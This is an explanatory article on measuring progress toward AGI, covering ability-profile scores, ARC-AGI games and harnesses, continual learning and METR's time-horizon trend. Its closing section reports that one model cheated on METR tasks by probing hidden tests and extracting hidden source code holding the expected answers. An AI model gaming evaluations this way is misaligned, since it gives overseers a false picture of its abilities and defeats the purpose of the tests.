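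Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps by how hard they would be to close. They expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with vision, hearing, speed, false recall and most of the rest. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

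Full marks in the other nine domains would total only 90%, so this forecast is largely about memory. Memory still seemed to be a problem in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented results from a complex board game suggesting that AI struggles to learn from experience.

### An average that punishes weakness

An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for an absent memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and proposes replacing the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

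$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With $p=1$ the result is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but as $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores.

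Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its ordinary average is $(9\times 90+0)/10=81\%$, which puts it most of the way to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is zero because one score is zero, so by that measure the system has made no progress toward AGI.

Fourati does not choose between them. The proposed score is the average of $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ over every value of $p$ from −1 to 1:

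$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp$$

The table compares the example with Fourati's results for the two OpenAI models. The starting figure for GPT-5 is 58% because Fourati used an earlier version of its score.

| Kind of average | $p$ | Nine domains at 90%, one at zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 81% | 27% | 58% |
| In between | 0.5 | 73% | 16% | 50% |
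| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | −1 to 1 | 32% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 also had a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero too. But Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which brings the mean to 16%. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the same results would give GPT-5 about 10%.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the system in the example raised its worst domain from zero to 10%, its ordinary average would rise by one point, to 82%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 72%. The score should go up, since a little memory is worth far more than none, but such a large jump is hard to believe, especially when a zero on Hendrycks's scale can mean that a model narrowly missed a pass mark. A geometric mean only makes sense if zero means that the ability is absent.

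Fourati's outside evidence is weak. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's combined score of 24% than to 58%. But percentages on unrelated tests need not match, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have given a different result.

How much a weakness should lower the score depends on the work. The ordinary average is roughly right for a system that answers one-off questions, since it hardly needs long-term memory. Fourati's stricter score is the better guide for a system that replaces an employee, because that job requires nearly all ten abilities.

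### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not calculate a total. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

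The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Mathematics is not a separate faculty, and mathematical knowledge counts as part of memory. The group leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it separately.

The group also sets rules for choosing tasks. Each faculty needs tasks that isolate it, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The questions should stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of human ability. Formats should vary because a system may be unusually good or bad at one of them, such as multiple choice.

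The comparison group of adults who have finished secondary school then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. If a system beat 95% of them at reasoning but only 20% at learning, its profile would show both figures with their margins of error. The margins matter because the same AI can give very different answers to the same question.

Such a profile would show where a system falls below the typical person, which a total of 57% does not. However, the published profiles are of imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the group is still building them with academic researchers. Its method is more careful than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the group has not yet used it to measure how far any real system is from AGI.

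The two methods could also give the same model different scores. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can do, regardless of how, and they include its built-in tools. A model that keeps notes and consults them two days later could do well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues switch external tools off, so the same model might score zero. An employer would probably not care whether a worker remembered a client's name or looked it up, as long as it was right.

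### Human tests in machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes patterns in human test results, and machines need not share them. Among people, skill at solving new puzzles strongly predicts performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI, so they treat puzzle-solving as one ability among ten, not as a measure of overall intelligence.

A test can also measure different abilities in people and machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people look at a grid of shapes and choose the piece that completes the pattern. Psychologists use it to test reasoning, because nearly everyone can see the shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the shapes as a written description, and then did better than most people. The picture version had largely tested those models' vision. To correct for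 this, Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly give half the marks to each version.

Other tests are harder to fix. To earn the point for naming things quickly, a system must show only a small Stroop effect, the delay people experience when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The delay arises because people cannot help reading the word. A machine might avoid the delay just because it doesn't read the word automatically, so a pass would be weak evidence that it names things well.

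Burnell and colleagues argue that if a system does well on many private tasks in different formats, a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the result. But they concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to an AI's performance on practical work. Until someone finds, for example, that models with better memory scores do better on month-long projects, these profiles are more useful for describing systems than for predicting what they can do.

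Majumdar argues that "human level" cannot define AGI because it is a sociological comparison. He says people differ in education, culture and access to tools, so there is no standard human to compare a machine with. He adds that humans are not truly general either, since they are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and hopeless at others, such as arithmetic with large numbers.

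Scoring AI against people is a comparison, which works well enough once the comparison group is specified. Burnell and colleagues name their group and propose to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues are vaguer. Their "well-educated adult" has mastered every tested domain, which takes much more than a degree. Their pass marks also vary, from the level of a typical well-educated adult for listing ideas quickly to the 90th percentile for full marks on Raven's matrices. Many graduates would lose points on the calculus alone, so a score of 100% describes an unusually accomplished person.

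Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are arbitrary too. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. They warn that the total score can mislead and advise publishing the full profile of scores beside it.

GPT-5's score depends on how the domains are weighted. Leaving out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, raises it from 57% to 60%. Leaving out the three domains closest to schoolwork (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) instead lowers it to 40%. A claim that GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI" therefore means little. Its lead over GPT-4 is more reliable, because GPT-5 scored at least as well in all ten domains and no choice of weights can put it behind.

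## Learning new skills and remembering them

A profile of mental abilities describes the skills a model already has. François Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and has developed a formula and a series of tests for doing so.

### Two formulas for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known earlier attempt at a formula. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, so a maze, a chess game and a job all count. The formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

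$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment in the set $E$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that try simple explanations first.

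Deep Blue scores very badly by this formula. Chess is fairly complicated, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best action. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can work out $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition for practical tests to approximate.

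In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet rejects their universal scale by name. Human intelligence is specialised too, he argues. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on the kinds of task that people can learn. Legg and Hutter's formula also takes no account of how an agent came by its abilities, so a system with the answers built in scores as well as one that works them out. Chollet's formula charges for that help:

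$$I=\underset{T\in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

$T$ is a task within the chosen scope, $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much solving it matters. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. In the fraction, $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E$ is the relevant new information it received in training. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution was missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

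Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge, $P=0.1$, and reach the same skill on a task with $GD=0.5$. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its fraction is $0.5/(0.1+0.4)=1$. The second needs 0.9, so its fraction is $0.5/(0.1+0.9)=0.5$, and it counts as half as intelligent as the first on that task. A system that starts with the solution has a $GD$ of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

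Chollet's quantities also depend on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He also makes the simplifying assumption that a system starts each new task with a blank memory, which matters for judging today's models. As written, his formula measures how efficiently a system learns, not whether it remembers, though he notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning.

### Three versions of one test

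Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. It relies only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as knowing that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. It avoids words, numerals and cultural symbols.

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on black, and the rule is to fill every enclosed space with yellow. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. For example, a puzzle might include a key that assigns a colour to each number of holes, and the solver has to count the holes in every shape and recolour it to match. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

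ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click, but gets no instructions or stated goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to discover that by trying things, and later levels combine what they learned on earlier ones.

| Version | An early AI score | A late 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
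| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, the 2020 competition winner | 98.5%, several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, the 2025 competition winner | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, GPT-6.2 with the better harness |

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for five years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest version, the 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, a method that briefly retrains a model on the examples it is given. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 made great progress by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering.

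AI systems made much faster progress on the second version. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the main advance of that year as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC Prize reported that in December 2025 a system of this kind, built on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, while the best ordinary model scored 37.6% at $2.20. Seven months later GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

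Some of this progress may come from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it does not show how much that raised its score. ARC Prize suspects that companies, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that little was left to work out. For the third version, it designed the private games to be unlike the public ones.

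### Counting moves

A model that tries every button will eventually finish many games, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions it needs. The score for each level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a typical successful person took and $a$ is the number the AI took. An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the last one carries a third of the marks, so an AI that never finishes it can score at most 67%. ARC Prize also stops a model after five times the human number of actions, at which point a success would earn only 4%.

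A score of 100% describes a good human player, so a model could score far lower and still play about as well as most people. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. The baseline $h$ comes only from people who completed the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games.

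### GPT-6 Astra's result

ARC Prize ran Astra on the private games at six levels of reasoning effort. It used both the standard harness, which kept only Astra's own notes, and the better one, called the provider adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
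| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter is 36 points, which is still very large. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score steeply with the standard harness, presumably because Astra had to work the game out again at every move, but made little difference with the adapter.

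The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller record of what had happened in the game.

Bigio and Sanders had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this explanation.

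Unlike the adapter, some harnesses contain help with the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This suggests the harness's designers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

ARC Prize still has reason to keep the standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same conditions and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The harness is a strange handicap when comparing a model with a person, since human testers had no notepad but could use their memories. It is a good test of how well a model chooses what to write down, and models are improving at that. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

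Astra's notes were unusually good. It invented a shorthand for positions, controls and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate run on tu93, in which it could also write code, it built a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat, predicted the patrols, and then wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, felt vindicated. He added that the key question is how robust this ability is.

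Astra used moves efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Why a perfect score is not AGI

With the adapter, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize acknowledges that it was wrong to expect people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

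He and his colleagues still have good reasons not to call Astra AGI. The games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed, reachable goal. Real work often has neither feature. A manager who repeats last year's successful pitch may lose the client, and nobody can say exactly when a company's strategy is finished. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

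The games are also short. Successful testers took about eight minutes per game and didn't need anything they had learned in one game to play the next. Each task starts afresh, as in Chollet's formula, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can still use what it learned days earlier.

### Why models stop learning

A model's lasting skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally don't change a model's weights after releasing it. The text of a conversation can change what the model does while that text is in its input, but the weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts with the same skills. With continual learning, a model would keep gaining lasting skills from its work.

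The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for a new task can damage old abilities, because the same weights support many abilities at once. A practical obstacle is that millions of people use a single copy of the weights, so one customer's secrets could leak to another if the model learned from both. A company would also have to repeat its safety tests on a model that changed every day. Developers instead use four partial replacements for lasting memory.

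**Long context** serves as short-term memory until the record becomes too long. OpenAI found that models do slightly worse when the context is nearly full. Summaries free up space but lose details that may matter later.

**Saved notes** let an agent keep what it has learned after its context runs out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files and reread them later. This system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a free Chinese model on a single graphics card. Notes fail when the model does not identify what is worth recording, which is presumably what happened to Astra under the standard harness. They are also a poor way to store skills that are hard to put into words, such as swimming.

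In **retrieval**, the harness stores a full record, and the model searches it when necessary instead of remembering. Alexis Fox and her co-authors won the first paper prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a system that lets a model search its whole history of play by writing code. A search can recover details that a summary would lose, but the model has to know what to look for, whereas a person who has been burnt by a hot pan is careful with the next one without having to search for the memory.

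**Fine-tuning**, or further training, is the only one of the four that changes the weights, so it comes closest to human learning. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small model write its own study material about a passage and then train on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the text in view, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, another example of catastrophic forgetting.

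### Do agents improve with practice?

A direct test of memory is to give an agent a series of related tasks and see whether it improves. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford let GPT-4o keep a "cheatsheet" while it played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Its success rate rose from 10% to 99%. At some point it solved a puzzle by writing a short program that tried the combinations, then saved the program and reused it.

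Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, tried passing notes from one model to another. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games without notes. With notes from GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42 and wrote a third as much text per game. This is a vendor's test of its own idea, and the notes probably worked like a walkthrough by an earlier player. Even so, the test demonstrates an advantage that people lack, since one copy of an AI can learn something and immediately give its notes to thousands of others.

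Both experiments were well suited to written notes, because a short program or a list of rules contained nearly everything worth remembering. Epoch AI's board-game results of July 2026, however, suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. A complex game against opponents requires judgement about positions that never quite repeat, which is much harder to write down.

### A basic flaw or an engineering problem

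In a spring 2026 paper co-written by Chollet, ARC Prize argues that reasoning models have a basic flaw: they succeed only when their training covered the subject well and something can check their answers exactly. On this view, companies extend AI to a new field by paying for data and automatic checks, so people are still doing the adapting. ARC Prize contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says does not depend on knowledge of the subject.

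That contrast is too strong, because most people reason badly about chess until they have played a lot of it. The paper also appeared less than five months before Astra mastered private games that its makers had never seen. Companies may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, as ARC Prize feared they would, in which case part of the argument would still hold. But the claim that these models cannot adapt to new situations is now much harder to defend.

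A second argument, from Joscha Bach, is that models have to read far too much. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), roughly 100,000 times as much.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to build a different kind of AI, agrees that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he disputes that children learn from less data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that some two megabytes a second reach the brain through the eyes. That comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, similar to all the text used to train a large model. LeCun argues that text is the wrong data because it leaves out most of how the physical world behaves. Children who are blind from birth pose a difficulty for this argument, because they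 miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn to reason well.

Defenders of language models reply that a child does not start from nothing either, since evolution did much of the training in advance. Chollet anticipated this in 2019, arguing that genes can carry only a little information about the world, most of which people share with other primates. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds, which supports his argument. Evolution probably gave children mainly a good way of learning rather than a store of facts.

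Small models offer some evidence that neural networks don't need so much data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on little more than the puzzles. Faisal reports that a similar attempt, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These are impressive results for systems trained without any text. But Vakde's model got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and he still considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI.

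For a company that wants to use AI, the cost of the original training matters less, because the developer has already paid it. It matters more whether the finished model can learn a job that its training did not cover and keep getting better at it. The engineers have the better evidence that models can learn new jobs, at least for tasks with clear rules. Whether models can keep improving is less settled. Notes and retrieval work for anything a model can write down, but an agent that relies on them has to reread them whenever it resumes the job, and it has more to read as it gains experience, whereas an employee gets faster. The critics will have a point about memory, even if they were wrong about learning, unless further training can make a model faster with experience without erasing what it already knows.

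## How long a task AI can finish alone

Poor memory does more harm on long jobs than on short ones, so a useful measure of an AI agent is how long a job it can finish without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has tracked this since March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "time horizon". An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by the hours a human expert would need.

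### From stopwatch to curve

METR uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's length is $\sqrt{2\times 8}=4$ hours, while the ordinary average would be five.

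An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which with logarithms to base 2 is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length $t$, and $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

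To find the 80% horizon, set $p=0.8$ and solve for $t$:

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, and its log-odds of success fall by $\beta=0.6$ each time the task length doubles. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, the task must be $\ln 4/\beta=1.39/0.6\approx 2.3$ doublings shorter, or about 2 hours long.

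| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This agent's horizon is ten hours, two hours or three minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures but not a 99% figure, and one of the measure's main authors explained why in a January note for METR (2026). Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

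### What an eight-hour horizon means

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep running by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an "eight-hour" task in an hour or two. Stringing small tasks together doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

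An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day's work in any job, because the people METR timed were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so a task that took those people eight hours may take a long-serving employee much less time.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but the horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's original software tasks and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

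Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In a follow-up, they scored much lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, which a 50% horizon doesn't show. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. For an employer, this is better than a 50% chance of success on every task, provided someone can tell in advance which tasks the agent will always fail.

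### A trend that got steeper

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* still gives a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period, but only 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Estimates for individual models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

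METR's next big revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

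| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | |
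| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on the new tasks | |

A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 10.

Even people close to the data expected slower progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is at the top of her range.

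METR's original trend implied that agents would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in about 2030. Going from 40 hours to 167 is just over two doublings. At the latest rate, those would take less than eight months, which would bring the date forward to 2027.

However, it is unclear what a one-month horizon would mean, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. The January note acknowledges that no task in the collection can settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's feedback or entirely alone.

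The doubling time is the most trustworthy part of METR's results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because an error that makes every timing twice too long also makes every horizon twice too long, which leaves the doubling time the same. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would change. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

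The length of task AI can finish, measured in human time, may double steadily even if ability improves unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate directly how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2025 and 2026 more impressive than steady doubling suggests.

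*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives another reason to think the chart understates progress. METR requires the same success rate for tasks of every length, but people presumably also fail more often at longer tasks. An agent that succeeds at half of month-long projects might already be as reliable as the people it competes with.

None of this is much help in predicting the future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four reasonable curves that fit METR's January data equally well but give very different forecasts.

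### Running out of hard tasks

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend, and the uncertainty grows as models improve. In the January collection, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March analysis, it found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task labeled 16 hours could therefore easily take a person 5 hours or 50.

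METR suspects that many of its longest tasks take less time than their labels indicate, because extreme values in noisy data are often exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction, and counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is hard raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections would roughly cancel out, but a figure that depends on them doing so deserves little confidence.

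No task in that collection was longer than 30 hours, which causes a second problem. METR needs plenty of failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. When a model passes nearly every task, the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length depends on a few results at either end.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall when the model improves. In METR's analysis, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The failures had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. Someone comparing two models by their 50% horizons could therefore prefer the one that fails more short tasks.

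Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the model's horizon even more, from 12 hours to about 7. METR thinks it more likely that the model was simply very good at a few of those tasks than that Anthropic had trained it on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not.

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it used its own tests only to supplement other evidence. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with what it knew about earlier models.

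This is a sensible response to a shortage of hard tasks, but it makes METR depend more on the companies it is checking. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The longer tasks in the November update raise the maximum task length that can be measured. Timing humans on them is still expensive, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task costs far more than paying them for an afternoon.

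### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to raise a score as cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

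METR normally marks such attempts as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that choice made an enormous difference.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
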